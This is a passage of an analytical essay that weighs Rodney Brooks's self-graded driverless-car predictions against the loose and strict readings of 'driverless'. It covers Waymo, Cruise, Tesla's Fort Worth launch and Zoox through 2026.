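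The 2019 promise remains unfulfilled. Customers' cars were still not in the network in mid-November 2026, when Musk said trials might begin in December. A few weeks earlier, Tesla's vice-president for AI had given a date of roughly the second quarter of 2027. Musk also told shareholders on 3 December that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month, although Dow (2026) had pointed out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would not be able to use them. His newest goal, reported in Autohaus' *Musk* (2026), is for Teslas to drive themselves everywhere in 2027. Given his record, that date deserves very little weight, but the seven cities mean it is no longer safe to assume he will never succeed.

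### Nine questions for a "driverless" announcement

In December 2020, headlines said that Cruise was testing "fully driverless" cars in San Francisco. Each car had an employee in the passenger seat who could stop it, and another employee watched remotely. Brooks responded in his January 2021 scorecard with nine questions for reporters to ask any company making such a claim. A year later, he had seen savvier reporters asking similar questions, though he didn't know whether they had read his blog.

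The table condenses his questions and applies them to Tesla's launch in Fort Worth on 2 November 2026. The answers come from Lambert's report on the Austin detour, Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), and IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), which relayed Tesla's announcement.

| Question for the company | Fort Worth |
|---|---|
| 1. Is an employee in the car, and can they stop it or take over? | No employee in the car |
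| 2. Can a remote person monitor, stop or redirect it? How many cars does each person watch today? | Tesla staff move stuck Cybercabs remotely; no number given |
| 3. Does a chase vehicle follow, and can someone in it stop the car? | Not stated |
| 4. Does the service run only at certain times of day? | Rides began at 6 a.m.; no hours given |
| 5. Does it continue in really bad weather? | Not stated |
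| 6. What area does it cover, and which streets does it avoid? | Not stated; Cybercabs in Austin could not use highways in September |
| 7. Can it stop anywhere, including a few metres further on if the passenger asks? | Not stated |
| 8. Can the passenger change the destination or get out early? | Not stated |
| 9. Can the passenger talk to the car itself, without a remote person? | Not stated |

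Fort Worth passes the loose reading, which depends only on the first question. It probably fails the strict reading, which depends on the second, although Musk's remark about stuck cars concerned the Cybercab and came a month after the launch. A reporter would also have to ask whether the staff steer the cars or, like Waymo's staff, only advise them.

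## How Brooks grades himself, and whether the grades hold up

The choice between the loose and strict readings also affects Brooks's own record, and here he is both the forecaster and the judge.

### What the colours mean

In January 2019 Brooks chose a colour for each possible result: green for an accurate date, red for one that proved too pessimistic, and blue for one that proved too optimistic, such as a BY date that passes without the event. He also set aside a paler blue for a NET date that had turned green but whose event still hadn't happened years later. Only pale blue marks a NET date as too optimistic. He first used it in January 2022, for the dedicated freeway lane, after calling himself "technically correct" about the lane a year earlier.

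In January 2023 Brooks counted 14 green predictions across cars, AI and space travel, against one red and one blue. Four of the greens were new, so there must have been ten the year before, but in his January 2022 post he still gave the figure as five, as he had since 2019. Much of the imbalance comes from the NET dates, which turn green if they pass without the predicted event happening.

Six of the driverless-car predictions had come due by January 2025, and Brooks judged that none of the events had happened. Three predictions were about the two kinds of special lane and the self-parking garage, which nobody was trying to build. He marked a fourth, on package delivery by driverless vehicle, correct after Amazon gave up a project to do it. The grades that people dispute are the other two, on taxi services.

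In January 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing". It covers events that look like something he had said would take much longer, but that rely on different technology from what people had been promised. The category has no verdict of its own, but in practice it keeps a prediction from being marked red. In July 2026 Brooks wrote that in such cases "I do want to claim accuracy". His two examples are taxis that rely on remote staff and "flying cars" that are electric helicopters. His case is stronger for flying cars, because the 2018 post defined the term and the helicopters, which have no wheels to drive on, don't fit the definition.

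### The first taxi service

Brooks predicted that the first driverless taxi service in a major US city would arrive no earlier than 2022. Waymo came close to refuting this in Chandler, where it began carrying passengers without a driver in the car in 2019.

Brooks gave several reasons in January 2020 for not counting the Chandler service. Chandler was a suburb, and only the 84th largest city in the country. The service was closed to the general public, and its riders, about 1,500 a month by then, were not allowed to talk about what went wrong. A remote safety driver watched every ride. The cars also stayed off the road in the rain, but that isn't a valid objection because his own prediction allowed for limits on weather. Chandler's size is a fair reason not to call it "major", although it would qualify for his later prediction about 50 of the 100 biggest US cities.

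The public opening in October 2020 removed one of the better objections, and in January 2021 Brooks's main objection was the remote overseers. That month he wrote questions for reporters to ask, including whether a remote person could set a point for a stuck car to drive to. So he already counted advice, as well as remote steering, as human help almost three years before the *New York Times* reported on Cruise's remote staff.

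A year later Brooks graded the prediction correct. He wrote that the event "still didn't happen in any meaningful way, even in Chandler", where staff watched from a base, rescue crews sometimes brought a driver out to a car, and the number of rides was tiny. He added that his date would probably prove wildly optimistic.

The date changed in that post from NET 2022 to NET 2021, and stayed that way in every later version. Brooks did not mention the change. In January 2025 and January 2026 he wrote that he had never altered the first three columns of his tables, and the date is in the second. The change was probably a copying slip, since the freeway lane prediction two rows above has NET 2021. The earlier year makes the prediction slightly easier to get right, because there is one year fewer in which a service opening would make it wrong. The change does not affect the grade, which would differ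 only if a qualifying service had first opened during 2021. Chandler had opened before that, and the passenger on Cruise's first driverless pickup in San Francisco, late in 2021, was a Cruise employee.

Brooks took three trips in Cruise cars in one evening in May 2022, and the following January he described Cruise as "a truly driverless taxi service". It had about 32 cars, which ran in good weather from around 10:30 at night to 5 in the morning and avoided the busiest districts. By the end of 2022 it was charging for rides. This was very nearly the service he had described in 2018, and it arrived in the first year that his NET 2022 prediction allowed.

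In January 2024, after the news about Cruise's remote staff, Brooks reversed himself and wrote in capitals that the service was not driverless. He said he would assume the same of Waymo unless it clearly said otherwise. This is evidence against the criticism that he chooses whichever definition suits him, because the strict definition of driverless turned an almost perfectly timed forecast into one whose event still hasn't happened. His surprise at the news is harder to defend. He had written his questions for reporters partly in response to Cruise's remotely monitored test cars, yet he later rode in Cruise's cars and called them driverless.

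### What "driverless" meant in 2018

Brooks maintains that he hasn't changed the definition. In January 2022 he wrote that when he made his predictions, a self-driving car meant one with nobody in the loop, whether at a company office, in a chase car or in the front seats.

The 2018 post offers little support for this. Brooks welcomed Waymo's "actual unoccupied cars" near Phoenix and shared, without objection, a tweet that called them the first "driverless driverless cars". He also enjoyed a joke that customers could recognise a driverless Uber because it had two people in front instead of one. Both remarks are about who is in the car, and his 2017 guess that remote drivers would be part of the solution is consistent with that focus. However, he also wrote in the 2018 post that he would try to be precise, that precision was "almost impossible", and that he expected to argue with people who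 claimed his predicted events had already happened.

The strict reading therefore dates from the January 2019 scorecard, which ruled out a human operating the car remotely. The definition came a year late, but Brooks wasn't reacting to a result he disliked, because every taxi service he knew of at the time still had a safety driver on board. The exclusion of remote advice is more open to suspicion, because he spelled it out only after the Chandler service had opened to the public.

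Many people took the loose reading for granted. After California approved round-the-clock paid rides in August 2023, the blog Jabberwocking argued that it was odd to keep asking when driverless cars would "really" arrive, because they already had.

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that remote help "is not what level 4 promises", citing a chart of the automation levels that shows nobody should need to take over a Level 4 car. SAE J3016, the standard behind that chart, does not support him. Its 2021 edition defines remote assistance much as California now does, with the software still doing all the driving. Brooks describes the remote staff's work in much the same way. A Waymo that gets advice can be a Level 4 car, but one that a remote person steers is not driving itself at that moment. The standard classifies who does the driving, though, and does not address how many people a company must employ,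 which is what Brooks cares about most.

### The prediction that may have failed

Brooks's hardest prediction to grade is that a taxi service with pick-up and drop-off anywhere the passenger likes, even within a restricted area, would arrive no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He declined to concede because there were humans in the loop and the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped.

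Readers immediately objected in a Hacker News discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025). One commenter accused Brooks of moving the goalposts because Waymo had proved his prediction wrong. Another thought that no service could ever satisfy him. The second commenter wrote that even if Waymo needed help only once in 1,000 miles, Brooks could multiply that rate by all the miles Americans drive and announce billions of interventions. A defender answered that a car operated by humans is not self-driving by any sensible definition. But the two sides disagree about what counts as operating a car, and the word describes remote driving much better than occasional advice.

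Brooks replies that the companies changed the meaning, because they promised cars that would drive themselves, including family cars, and delivered taxis with support crews. This is a good answer to the companies, and the missed forecasts tallied in the previous section support it. It is a weaker defence of his own prediction, which was about a taxi service, not whether the industry would keep its promises. His 2018 comparison with Uber, Lyft and conventional taxis is about what passengers get, and they get much the same ride whether or not someone in an office has advised the car.

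His complaint about stopping places has more support in the prediction's wording, which requires "arbitrary" locations. In 2024 Waymos sometimes let him out half a block from his house in the rain, and he couldn't change the spot. He had the same complaint after two dozen more rides in 2025. But the 2018 list contrasts this service with an earlier kind that uses marked stops, like a bus, and a taxi that stops half a block from the door is much closer to an Uber than to a bus.

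A third defence, which Brooks doesn't use in his comments on this prediction, is his condition that a service be a viable business. Waymo's revenue was running at about $350 million a year at the end of 2025, but that doesn't show that it makes a profit. Of the three defences, only this one rests on a condition Brooks stated plainly in 2018.

It isn't clear how Brooks has graded this prediction. Its row in the January 2025 and January 2026 tables lists "NET 2032" twice, and his comments beside it don't give a grade. In July 2026 he counted nine open predictions about cars, six of them with dates from 2031 to 2045. The table has seven dates in that range, so his count is correct only if he already considers this prediction closed.

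### The taxi predictions under both readings

Waymo told Brooks that it gave 4 million rides in 2024, or about 77,000 a week, compared with more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. At the end of 2025 it served San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, and it had promised to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026. Brooks wrote in July that he believed it would add them, although it had pulled back from freeway driving in May after several safety incidents.

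Zoox is far smaller. At the start of 2026, it gave free rides in cars with no steering wheel to people who had applied to ride, but only in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. By July it had expanded its San Francisco area, but Brooks still considered the service "not really available to the public".

The table leaves the profit condition aside.

| Prediction | Brooks's grade or comment | Loose reading | Strict reading |
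|---|---|---|---|
| First restricted service in a major city, NET 2022 | Correct (January 2022) | Correct and very well timed, with Cruise in San Francisco in 2022; wrong if Chandler, public from October 2020, is a major city | Correct, but the event still hasn't happened |
| Ten major cities, NET 2025 | Unlikely before 2050 (January 2025) | Correct; Waymo was in three cities when 2025 began | Correct |
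| 50 of the 100 biggest cities, NET 2028 | Correct, called early (July 2026) | Almost certain to be correct | Almost certain to be correct |
| Stops anywhere in a major city, NET 2032 | Looks like it, eight years early (January 2025) | Too pessimistic, unless half a block matters | Still open |
| All streets of Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village, NET 2035 | None yet | Still open | Still open |

Brooks commented on the part of the ten-city prediction about using the same cars with drivers at other times. He had expected privately owned Teslas to work this way, and wrote that he "got suckered" by the hype.

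Only the grade for the NET 2032 prediction clearly depends on how the prediction is read. If the profit condition applies as well, no company has yet proved any of the five predictions wrong. Cruise was losing $5 million a day when Brooks praised it, and Zoox wasn't charging for rides.

### The early calls of July 2026

In a July 2026 post, Brooks dropped the long tables because few of the remaining dates fall in the next several years. He will still write about the three fields every January and will mention each old prediction when its date arrives. In the same post, he graded seven predictions early, marking those with about six months left with one asterisk and those with about eighteen months left with two.

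Three of the seven predictions concern cars. Brooks predicted that no city would close an area to human drivers before 2027, which looks safe because none had done so. His prediction that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US sales before 2027 is also safe, since their share in 2025 was under 8.5 per cent. At least one of his early predictions was wrong. He had expected private companies to be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, and he conceded that he had been too optimistic when both companies offering such flights paused them.

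The third car prediction was about 50 cities. Brooks wrote that he had meant "really driverless" in 2018, but would relax this because the world had changed. He would now accept services in which a remote person can intervene, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. Even so, he didn't see how Waymo could double its number of cities in 2026 and then multiply that number by five in 2027.

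His arithmetic leaves out other companies, and the prediction doesn't say that one company must serve all 50 cities. Waymo's ten cities, if it opens them all, plus Las Vegas from Zoox and Tampa and Fort Worth from Tesla, make 13. Counting every large municipality inside a service area would add San Jose and Chandler, for a total of 15. That total would still have to more than triple in 2027 to reach 50 before 2028, the first year his date allows. If it doubled each year instead, it would reach 30 at the end of 2027 and pass 50 during 2028.

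A shortage of cars wouldn't necessarily prevent a faster expansion. Brooks cited an estimate of 36 Waymos in Atlanta in August 2025, and 35 more cities with fleets of that size would need 1,260 cars, less than half of Waymo's February 2026 fleet of about 3,000. Preparing new areas for service is a bigger obstacle. People drove Waymos up and down the peninsula south of San Francisco for much of 2025 before the company announced driverless service along the whole corridor. Brooks had also heard no plan from Waymo to reach 50 cities in 2027. His early call is very likely right.

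The 50-city prediction would have been just as safe without the concession about remote help, since no company is close to 50 cities whether or not remote help is allowed. Brooks did not extend the concession to the NET 2032 prediction, where it would make a difference. If he did, he would lose the first of his two reasons for saying that Waymo's San Francisco service doesn't count, leaving only his objection about where the cars stop.
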